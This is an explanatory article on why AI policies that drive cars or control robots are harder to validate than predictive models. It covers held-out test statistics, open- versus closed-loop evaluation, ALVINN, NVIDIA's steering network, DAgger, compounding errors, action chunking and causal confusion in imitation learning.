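# Why AI that acts in the physical world is harder to validate than AI that only predicts

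## What a held-out test proves for a prediction, and what changes when the output is an action

In engineering, validation means gathering evidence that a system will do its job acceptably well in the conditions where people will use it. The standard method in machine learning is to set part of the data aside, train a model on the rest, and then count how often the model is wrong on the part set aside. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. The method suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, but it is much less suited to a program that drives a car or moves a robot, because the program's actions change what happens to it next.

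### The arithmetic behind a test score

The developers of a photograph classifier want to know its true error, which is the share of all the photographs it might be given that it would label wrongly. Nobody can measure this directly, so developers estimate it from the fraction of a held-out test set that the classifier gets wrong. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares this to estimating the average height of a large population by measuring a sample.

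The step from sample to population rests on an assumption that statisticians abbreviate as i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Independent means that one test image gives no information about which image comes next. Identically distributed means that all the images come from the same source, and for the estimate to be worth anything in practice, that source must also supply the images in use. If this holds, and if the developers fixed the classifier before they looked at the test set, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance of a misleading score. In the form that Chan (2020), in *Lecture 25 Generalization*, gives for a single classifier, it reads:

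P( |measured error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²n)

Here n is the number of test images and ε is the margin. With n at 10,000 and the right-hand side set to 0.05, ε is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So if a classifier mislabels 8% of 10,000 test images, its true error lies between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so an engineer can bound its error rate without knowing how the network reaches its answers.

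The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images. It also widens when developers compare several candidates on the same test set. Chan's general version multiplies the right-hand side by the number of candidates, and with twenty candidates the margin for 10,000 images grows from 1.4 to about 1.8 percentage points. That correction covers only candidates fixed in advance. If a developer designs the next model after seeing how the last one scored, information has leaked from the test set, and Dive into Deep Learning warns that the set can never again be a true test set in the strict sense.

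For rare failures, a simpler result gives a tighter limit. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular injury has shown, at 95% confidence, only that the injury rate is below about 3%. For the photograph classifier, 10,000 images without a mistake would put the error rate below 0.03%, compared with Hoeffding's 1.4%. Like Hoeffding's bound, the rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use.

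### Replacing the classifier with a driving policy

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A car's policy takes in camera images and speed and outputs steering and braking. The state is the whole situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the road, and everyone else on it. The horizon, written T, is the number of decisions in one run. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 6,000.

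The obvious way to test a policy is to copy the photograph test. Record a good human driver, hold some of the recordings back, and measure how closely the policy's outputs match what the driver did. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out why this samples the wrong thing. For a policy π they take the distribution of states at each step t, given that π has been in control since the start, and average it over all T steps. The result, d_π, describes the situations that π gets itself into. The expected cost of a run depends on it directly:

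J(π) = T · E[ cost of π's action in state s ], with s drawn from d_π

The recordings come from a different distribution, d_expert, which consists of the situations a good driver gets into. The two distributions are certain to match only if the policy drives as the expert does, and the test was meant to check whether it does.

A toy case with invented numbers shows how two policies with the same test error can perform very differently on the road. Suppose every recorded frame shows a car in the middle of its lane. Policies A and B each choose the wrong steering in 0.1% of such frames, so they have the same error on held-out recordings. On the road, any such mistake puts the car near the lane's edge. A steers back at its next decision, so it spends about one decision in a thousand near the edge. B had no training examples of that position and keeps going outward. It never recovers from its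 first mistake, which has a 63% chance of happening within 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds. More test frames from the same driver would not reveal this difference, because none of the recordings show a car near the edge.

Hoeffding's inequality has not failed here. It gives a correct answer about d_expert, and the road asks about d_π. Nor can engineers simply calculate d_π and correct for it. The physics and the traffic are too complex, so, as Ross and colleagues point out, the only way to sample the distribution is to run the policy. (What happens to errors over a long run is a further matter. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that they can compound, in the worst case with the square of the horizon.)

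The test examples are also less independent of one another. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, recorded with three cameras at ten frames a second, which makes 108,000 validation images from one hour of driving. That is more than ten times as many images as in the photograph test, but a car waiting at a red light for a minute yields 1,800 nearly identical images, which should not be counted as 1,800 independent trials.

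The more natural unit is the complete run. If engineers let the policy drive n separate runs, with routes, weather and traffic chosen at random from the conditions of use, each run is an independent trial and the arithmetic of a held-out test applies again. Three hundred runs without a collision would put the collision rate below about 1% per run. But each trial is now a whole drive, and on a real road a failed one may injure somebody. Changing the policy also changes d_π, so runs by the old version are no longer a sample of how the new one will perform, whereas the photographs in a test set stay the same when the classifier changes.

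### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's outputs on recorded data, which those outputs cannot change. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy act, in simulation or in reality, so that its actions affect what it observes next. Codevilla and colleagues call these offline and online evaluation, and describe driving as "inherently active", unlike most computer vision tasks.

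A common open-loop score is displacement error, the distance between the path a policy predicts and the path the recorded driver took. Such scores are easy to compute, and anyone can reproduce them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, accepts them as a measure of how well a model fits recorded driving, but only as auxiliary evidence of driving quality, because they do not measure accumulating errors, interaction between road users, or the ability to recover.

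Open-loop replay also does not measure progress along the route. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, includes a closed-loop trial of two driving networks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their overall driving scores differed by only 0.02, but one got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions for the distance it covered. Open-loop replay could not have shown this trade-off, because the human driver in a recording has already determined how far the car gets.

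How well an open-loop score predicts driving depends on the score. Codevilla and colleagues found that networks with identical prediction error could drive very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods for a newer score, though it still put some methods in the wrong order.

Log replay is a halfway arrangement in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does (the ego vehicle is the one that the policy under test controls). *DriveE2E* (2025), another driving benchmark, uses log replay. It sorts evaluations by the source of the ego vehicle's observations and by what determines how other road users move.

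| Set-up | What the policy observes | How other road users move |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | The original recording | As in the recording |
| Log replay with simulated sensors | What the simulator generates for the ego vehicle's current position | As in the recording |
| Closed loop with reactive agents | What the simulator generates for the ego vehicle's current position | An algorithm controls them, and they respond to the ego vehicle |

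Log replay would expose policy B from the toy case, because the car drifts and the cameras show it. It would not show whether the driver behind brakes in time when the ego vehicle stops suddenly. Reactive agents simulate how people respond, but the simulated people may not behave like real ones.

### Which parts engineers can still test on recordings

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Traditionally it is a chain of four parts. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to work out what is around the car. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

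This division is convenient for testing. Finding a pedestrian in an image is close to the photograph problem, so engineers can score a perception module on labelled recordings. Problems arise where the modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that perception developers may be improving detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that a prediction module can produce forecasts the planner cannot use. The feedback partly affects even perception, because the planner determines the angle and distance from which the cameras will next view the pedestrian.

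An end-to-end network replaces the chain with one learned system, which developers train as a whole to produce the final path or command. Many such networks still build maps and lists of objects internally, as Guan and colleagues stress, but training shapes these to serve the plan. Developers can then no longer test each part separately and add up the results, an approach Codevilla and colleagues call decomposition. They can only compare the output with what a recorded driver did, despite the limits of that comparison, or let the network drive.

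Whichever design a developer picks, performance on the road can differ from a score on recordings for three reasons. The first is feedback, the effect of the policy's actions on its own later observations. The second is that other agents (drivers, cyclists and pedestrians) respond to what this vehicle does, perhaps differently from how they responded to the human in the recording. The third is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the data and the conditions in use. In its mildest form, covariate shift, only the inputs change and the right answer for each stays the same. For example, a stop sign under snow looks unfamiliar but still means stop. Developers try to limit distribution shift by declaring an operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work), though unexpected situations can still occur inside that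 domain.

### Supervised models have some of these troubles too

The i.i.d. assumption can fail in ordinary supervised learning too. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, for years the standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, many times Hoeffding's margin for a test set of 10,000 images. The task and categories were unchanged, and the paper attributes the fall to slightly harder images. The models' ranking barely changed, so the old test set still identified the best models even though it gave the wrong error rates. A ranking by score would not have helped choose between the toy policies A and B, because their scores were identical.

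In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical models for 18 to 24 months after a healthcare organisation had put them into routine use. All had passed validation, and nobody altered them during the study. One of them estimates the risk that an inpatient will need intensive care within 24 hours. The chance that it ranks a patient who will need intensive care above one who will not fell slowly, from 0.82 at validation to 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks matches reality and lower when the predictions are too extreme, fell faster, from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. Changes in the patients' demographics explained little of this decline, which tracked missing and late data more closely. This suggests that the model got worse mostly because staff changed how they recorded their work, though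 the study is observational.

A model's performance can vary by place as well as over time. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model from the medical-records company Epic, in use at 731 hospitals, on about 227,000 patient encounters at four US health systems. The model had been fine-tuned on each site's own data, and it ranked patients well at all four. Yet the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's alarm threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

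These failures come from distribution shift alone, and the remedy is comparatively easy because one fresh sample from the new conditions can be used to test every candidate model. The remedy gets harder when the prediction itself changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that when drivers hear a traffic jam is forecast, they avoid the road and the jam does not form. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such effects made sound economic forecasting impossible. Three later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes, if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

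This problem is formally similar to the driving problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines the phenomenon as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model, and researchers in the field look for models that do well on the distribution the models themselves induce. Ross and colleagues set the same objective for imitation learning, with a policy in place of the model. The two problems differ in speed and repetition. A bank sees the effects of its decisions months later, as a statistic about many borrowers, while a driving policy encounters the result of its last decision a tenth of a second later, in the same run, and must act on it.

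Running a model on live cases without using its output is also a better test of a predictor than of a policy. When the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied switched to the new sepsis model, they kept the old one scoring live patients with its alarms turned off. The patients' later records showed which of its warnings would have been right. Car developers can do something similar by running a policy in a vehicle that a human is driving. The roads and weather are real, but the test is still open-loop because the human's steering, not the policy's, determines what the cameras record next.

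## ALVINN and the steering networks that drifted off the road

The earliest neural networks that steered vehicles already showed a gap between scoring well on recordings and driving well. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. In its later form, ALVINN used imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Behaviour cloning, the plain supervised version of imitation learning, treats each recorded observation as an input and the expert's action as the right answer.

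### A network that saw only good driving

Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version of the network on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on a human driver's steering. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. On new artificial images, the network chose a direction within two steps of the correct one, on a scale of 45 steering directions, about 90% of the time. Pomerleau then let it steer along a simulated road that scrolled in response, a test he called "more informative". The network drove for several miles without leaving the road, despite its errors on the still images. One likely reason is that the training images included views from off-centre positions.

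These images took about six hours to compute, and they did not always match real roads. When the artificial roads curved less than the test road, the network failed at sharp bends. Pomerleau therefore switched to training the network on human driving, as *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes. While a person drove the Navlab, the network received each camera image as its input and the driver's current steering direction as the desired output.

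A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the network would have no examples of steering back, like policy B in the previous section. Pomerleau had anticipated this when he wrote in the 1989 report that the network must also be shown how to recover from a mistake. After training on many nearly identical images from a long straight stretch, the network would also lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead everywhere.

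To fix this, Pomerleau used software to generate the missing views. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of position. It moved nearby parts of the image further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and adjusted the driver's steering direction for each shift. The network trained on a store of 200 images, and the software replaced 15 of them each time a new camera frame arrived. Ten of those 15 were the images on which the network had the lowest error, which kept straight road from filling the store.

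After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, ALVINN could drive on parts of the road it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the Navlab's top speed. It drove up to half a mile at a time, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult intersection. But shifting the training images could not add events the camera never recorded. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a later paper on ALVINN, a typical four-minute training drive included few if any passing cars, and the network could steer erratically when one appeared.

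### NVIDIA's side cameras

Twenty-five years later, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA used the same remedy with a much larger network and about 72 hours of driving. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) warned in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that a network trained only on the human driver's data would let the car "slowly drift off the road". They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the central camera would have seen if the car had been further left or right, and they paired those images with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

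*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a simpler exercise that the team did first. They attached three cameras to the front of a car and trained a network to identify which camera had taken a given image. A steering network needs much the same ability, because it has to recognise from the view alone that the car is off-centre.

The engineers simulated other shifts, and a car pointing in the wrong direction, by warping the image from the nearest camera. The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings, but Bojarski and colleagues found that it did little harm to training. They chose the size of each shift at random, with a spread twice as wide as they had measured in human drivers.

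They also tested the network in closed loop before it went on the road. Their simulator took recorded video, warped each frame to show the view from wherever the network had steered the virtual car, and reset the car whenever it was more than a metre off-centre. This is log replay with simulated sensors, as described in the previous section. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the engineers assumed in simulation, that would mean about one takeover every five minutes.

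Both remedies depend on an engineer guessing which mistakes the network will make. This is easy for lane keeping, because a car can be too far left, too far right or pointing the wrong way, and simple geometry gives the correction. It is much harder for a car that has entered a junction too fast, because the right action depends on what other road users are doing.

### How one mistake can cost the rest of a run

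Pomerleau had described the problem but not how bad it could get. Ross and Bagnell worked this out in 2010. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε per decision, averaged over the situations that arise in an expert's runs. Testing the policy on held-out recordings of driving estimates ε. Suppose also that each of the T decisions in a run gets a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. The argument then has four steps.

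1. Start the policy and the expert in the same situation, with the same traffic and weather. Their runs are identical for as long as the policy chooses the expert's action.
2. The chance that the policy makes at least one mistake during the run is no more than the sum of its chances at each decision, which is Tε.
3. A run without a mistake costs what the expert's run costs. A run with a mistake costs at most T, because in the worst case every decision costs 1.
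4. The extra cost of using the policy is therefore at most the chance of a mistake times the most it can cost, Tε × T.

Written with J for the expected cost of a run, as before, the result is:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If each mistake affected only the decision where it happened, the extra cost would be Tε. The additional factor of T comes from the third step, which allows the policy to do anything after its first mistake.

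In a simple model of this effect, the first mistake spoils every later decision, as it did for policy B. Decision t is good only if the policy has made no mistakes through decision t, which has probability (1 − ε)^t. The expected number of bad decisions in a run of T decisions is the sum of 1 − (1 − ε)^t over the run, or T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε. The table gives the results for an error rate ε of 0.001 and ten decisions a second.

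| Length of run | Decisions (T) | Bad decisions if mistakes do not spread (Tε) | Bad decisions if the first mistake spoils the rest | Upper limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 60 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 6 | 5,003 | 36,000 |

From the first row to the second, the run becomes ten times longer and the number of bad decisions grows about 83-fold, close to the hundredfold increase that quadratic growth would give. By ten minutes nearly every run has gone wrong at some point, so the growth slows, and the upper limit is useless because it exceeds the number of decisions in the run. The runs also vary widely around these averages. About 55% of one-minute runs contain no mistakes, and the other 45% have around 330 bad decisions each.

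A policy can reach the limit of 360. Suppose it is wrong 60% of the time at the first decision and never wrong at the other 599 as long as it stays in the expert's situations. Its average error on recordings is still 0.001. If it never recovers from a bad start, it makes 0.6 × 600 = 360 bad decisions on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a second mistake cancels the first. Their formula for it gives about 126 bad decisions in a one-minute run, so occasional lucky recoveries do not help much.

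Under the bound, a measured error of 0.1% could mean less than one bad decision a minute, or hundreds. The bound does not imply that most mistakes ruin the rest of a drive, and in practice most do not.

### DAgger: letting the policy make its mistakes during training

When the recordings lack the situations a policy gets into, one solution is to let the policy reach those situations and then ask the expert what to do in them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

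1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Put that policy in control and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

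The expert may also make some of the decisions when the early policies are run, because a weak policy acting alone can fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u, which measures how hard mistakes are to undo. More exactly, u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of the policies satisfies:

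J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the situations collected over the rounds. If an expert could recover from any mistake within 20 decisions, or two seconds, and ε′ were 0.001, the middle term for a one-minute run would be 12, compared with 360 for behaviour cloning. This advantage disappears if even the expert cannot recover, as when a car has gone over a cliff, because u is then about as large as T. The advantage also shrinks if ε′ is higher than the ε of behaviour cloning, which may well happen because one policy now has to handle both good positions and bad ones.

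Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the correct steering. A very simple policy set the kart's steering five times a second, using a weighted sum of the pixel colours in an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

Behaviour cloning did not improve as the player recorded more laps, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from the edge of the track. SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, gradually mixes learned policies into the expert's. Its policy still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

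In a second experiment, with the game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A policy that had copied it would get stuck against an obstacle, because no recording showed what to do from that position. The policies that trained on situations they had gotten into themselves eventually learned to get free.

DAgger's drawbacks are in steps 2 and 3. Somebody has to let an imperfect policy act, which means losing a kart in a game but might kill someone on a road. The expert's job is also unnatural. Drivers normally feel the car respond to the wheel, but here they have to supply the right steering, moment by moment, for a car that isn't following it. Training on shifted images avoids both problems, but it covers only the mistakes an engineer thought of.

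### When the worst case applies

The quadratic bound describes the worst case across all tasks and policies, so a particular system can do better. NVIDIA's network drove reasonably well without DAgger. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) asks which tasks need an expert available during training. It divides tasks by whether the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly, and whether the expert's recordings cover the situations the learner will reach.

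In the "easy" regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy. With enough data, its error goes to zero, and so does that error multiplied by T². Behaviour cloning is then sufficient, and the right response to failures is more data and a more flexible network.

In the hard regime, some error always remains, perhaps because the expert sees things that the cameras miss, and the learner reaches situations that the expert never visited. Error of order T²ε is then unavoidable unless the expert helps repeatedly, as in DAgger.

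The Goldilocks regime, as Spencer and colleagues call it, lies between these. Some error remains here too, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, so no situation is more than C times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most T·C·u·ε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. If a human driver is near the lane's edge in one frame out of 10,000 and the learner in one out of 100, C is at least 100. With C at 100 and u at 1, the limit for a one-minute run is 60 bad decisions, which is a sixth of the general limit and a hundred times the limit without compounding.

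For this middle regime they propose ALICE, a family of methods that needs a good simulator but no further labels. The simulator shows which situations the learner reaches, and training then corrects for how these differ from the expert's, for instance by giving more weight to the expert's rare examples of them. If an expert drifted to the edge of the road only a few times, those few recoveries would get much more weight. ALICE can reduce the error to order Tε, provided the examples exist and the simulator is accurate.

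Spencer and colleagues also found that the standard benchmarks for imitation learning at the time were in the easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well. Success on them therefore does not show that a method could handle compounding errors on a real road. They speculated that many practical problems belong to the Goldilocks regime, but did not measure how many.

### Counting whole runs instead of decisions

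Foster, Block and Misra (2024) gave a more favourable analysis. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises it as showing that a longer run may not harm imitation if the learner minimises the log loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Added up over a run, it measures how probable the policy makes the expert's entire sequence of actions.

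The simplest case shows why that helps. Suppose there are a million possible policies, none of which acts at random, and the expert's is among them. The learner has 1,000 complete recorded runs and picks any policy that matches the expert at every decision in all of them. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction q of runs would pass this test with probability (1 − q)^1,000. The reasoning behind the rule of three, adjusted for a million candidates, gives 95% confidence that q is below about 1.7% for the chosen policy. This bound doesn't depend on the length of a run. The total error can still grow with T, because a longer run has more decisions that can go wrong, but it grows in proportion to T, not T².

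This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which holds the error per decision fixed as the run gets longer. In the newer analysis, longer recorded runs contain more decisions to learn from, so the error per decision falls. The newer result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy, as in the easy regime of Spencer and colleagues. It also concerns how many demonstrations training needs, so an engineer who has only a finished policy and its error per decision must still rely on the 2010 bound.

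### Steering has no exactly right answer

All these arguments count mistakes, which makes sense when a policy chooses from a list, such as the moves in a board game. But a steering angle is continuous, so a learned policy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, and by a strict count almost every decision is a mistake. It is more useful to measure how far the policy's angle is from the expert's, and small differences can grow.

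Simchowitz and colleagues proved that these errors can grow exponentially. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a car starts a tenth of a millimetre off its intended path and that offset grows by 2% per decision, the car will be more than 14 metres off after 600 decisions.

Surprisingly, the theorem covers systems that are exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly on its own, and that stay stable with the expert in control. Such systems are more forgiving than a car, which does not return to the middle of its lane when the wheel is held still. The expert's policy can also be smooth and deterministic. Even so, on some of these tasks, every smooth, deterministic learned policy has a larger error in use than the error achievable on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

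The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings are not enough to determine which system the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the experts poorly. Any policy that imitates well on the recorded situations therefore makes one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, random actions and no action at all did worse than the learned policies at first but better by the end, because their errors did not accumulate.

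The theorem applies to learners that have only the expert's recordings and do not know how the system responds to their actions. Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to reduce the problem for such learners. One is to record the expert in a wide enough spread of situations, which lets plain behaviour cloning work with limited compounding of errors. Pomerleau's shifted images were an early attempt to supply that spread artificially. Another is to use a more complicated policy. In their simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions before taking a new observation. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from such recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors, whatever form the policy takes.

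Like the quadratic bound, this result describes the worst tasks in a class. It does not show that steering a car, or any other particular task, is one of them.

### Why robots carry out several actions before looking again

Many current robot policies use action chunking: they predict a short sequence of actions and execute part of it, sometimes for as long as a second, before taking in a new observation. This usually raises the success rate, even though a robot that observes less often is slower to correct itself. A common explanation, based on the theory above, is that making fewer decisions shortens the effective horizon, which leaves less room for errors to compound.

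Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this against another explanation. People who demonstrate a task remember what they have just done and pause for reasons that no camera records. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two frames, so a policy that copies a pause has no record of how long it has been waiting and may wait forever. If it commits to a longer sequence of actions, it gets past the pause.

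The main experiment used a simulated robot arm that screws a leg onto a table. One programmed expert chose its actions using only information the policy could also see. Another had hidden habits, such as pauses of varying length and repeated attempts to line up the leg. The researchers trained diffusion policies on each expert's demonstrations and varied the number of actions the robot executed between observations, from 1 to 15.

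Policies that copied human demonstrators did best when the robot took an intermediate number of actions between looks. Policies that copied the expert with no hidden memory did best when the robot looked after every action, and their success fell almost steadily as the sequences got longer. Adding the hidden habits made longer sequences helpful again. Human and memoryless experts differed in the same way on three other simulated tasks.

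The team then reduced compounding error directly, to see whether longer sequences would lose their advantage. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best with four actions at a time, as expected if errors were compounding. From 200 demonstrations upward, more data made little difference to the best number of actions. The team also ran three rounds of a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over shortly before a failure and shows how to avoid it, adding 40 corrections per round. This fixed missed insertions and similar errors, but the best number of actions stayed the same for the expert with hidden habits and changed only slightly for the memoryless one.

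Giving the policy a longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden habits, policies that saw 12 to 20 past frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy with a two-frame memory executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag, the best number of actions to execute at a time fell from eight to two when the memory was extended from two frames to eight. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the success rates on these two tasks are imprecise.

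The dispute is still open. Zeng and colleagues report that an earlier study by Zhang and others found longer sequences helpful on a different task even when the expert had no hidden memory. They suggest that Zhang's team may have used too little training data. Another explanation they offer is that the team discarded the failed attempts of an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time, which may have made its behaviour seem to depend on hidden information. Zeng's team tested compounding error on one simulated task. Compounding mattered most when demonstrations were few and less once they covered more of the situations the policy reached, which fits the theory reasonably well.

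The choice of how many actions to execute makes a policy harder to validate from recordings. It is a setting for running the robot, so changing it doesn't affect the trained network or its error on held-out demonstrations. Yet Zeng and colleagues found that choosing it well could raise the success rate by tens of percentage points.

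## Driving networks that learned to copy their own past motion

ALVINN's recordings lacked certain positions, which Pomerleau could supply by shifting images. A network can also fail when its recordings contain every situation it needs, if they also contain a cue that is easier to learn from than the road. People brake, turn and wait for seconds at a time, so what a driver was doing a moment ago strongly predicts what the driver does next. A network that predicts the driver's next action from the car's recent motion can score well on held-out recordings while making little use of its view of the traffic. More recordings of the same kind may not help, because they contain the same cue.

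### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a simple example of two networks that learn to drive from the same video. Network A's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver presses the brake. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

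An invented example shows why a network that follows the light could score better on a held-out test than one that looks for pedestrians. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, ten a second, and the driver brakes once, for 30 frames, because a pedestrian steps out. The light in each frame shows what the driver did one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong in only two frames, when the driver first presses the brake and when the driver releases it, which gives an error of 0.2%. A network that looks for pedestrians and misjudges 1% of frames has five times that error. Once a network follows the light, recognising pedestrians could correct its answer in only those two frames, so training does little to teach it to recognise them. Adding a thousand times as much driving of this kind would leave the rule's error at 0.2%. But a network that followed the rule while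 driving a car would never brake, because the light stays off until something presses the brake.

The light is a valid cue in the log, but not once the policy controls the brake. Statisticians express the difference with the notation do(), which means setting a variable by force instead of observing it. In the toy recording, the driver is braking in 29 of the 30 frames where the light is on, so P(brake | light on) is 97%. If a mechanic wired the light to come on at random, the driver would ignore it and brake in 3% of frames whether it was on or off, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 3%. A network scores better on a held-out test by matching the first probability, but driving depends on the second.

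### Lower test error, worse control

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each task had two versions, only one of which showed the network the previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks had the same design and trained on the same demonstrations, and all reached almost zero error on demonstrations held out from training.

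Networks given the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had lower error on held-out data but scored lower when it played the game.

The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered 46% less distance and averaged about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the counts varied widely.

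### Finding the false cue by intervention

Closer study of the recordings may not reveal which cue is false. In the valley task, de Haan's team measured how much information each of three inputs carried about the expert's action. The false cue carried 0.65 bits, and the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71. A standard method of causal analysis measures how much each input adds to what the previous state and action already reveal. By that measure, all three fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them matters. The test fails because the previous state and action fully determine the car's current position and speed, so these two inputs add no new information.

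The team's remedy was to experiment:

1. Train one network on random subsets of its inputs, and tell it each time which inputs are missing. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets.
2. Let the network perform the task with one subset at a time, and record the total reward.
3. Estimate from these rewards how much each input helps, and try the promising subsets more often.
4. Keep the subset that comes out best.

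For the car and the hopping robot, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. It recovered all the performance lost to the false cue in Pong and UpNDown, and some of it in Enduro. In a second version, the expert gives the right action in situations where the subsets disagree most. This version needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, which took hundreds for the car and tens of thousands for the robot, but it did not work on the Atari games.

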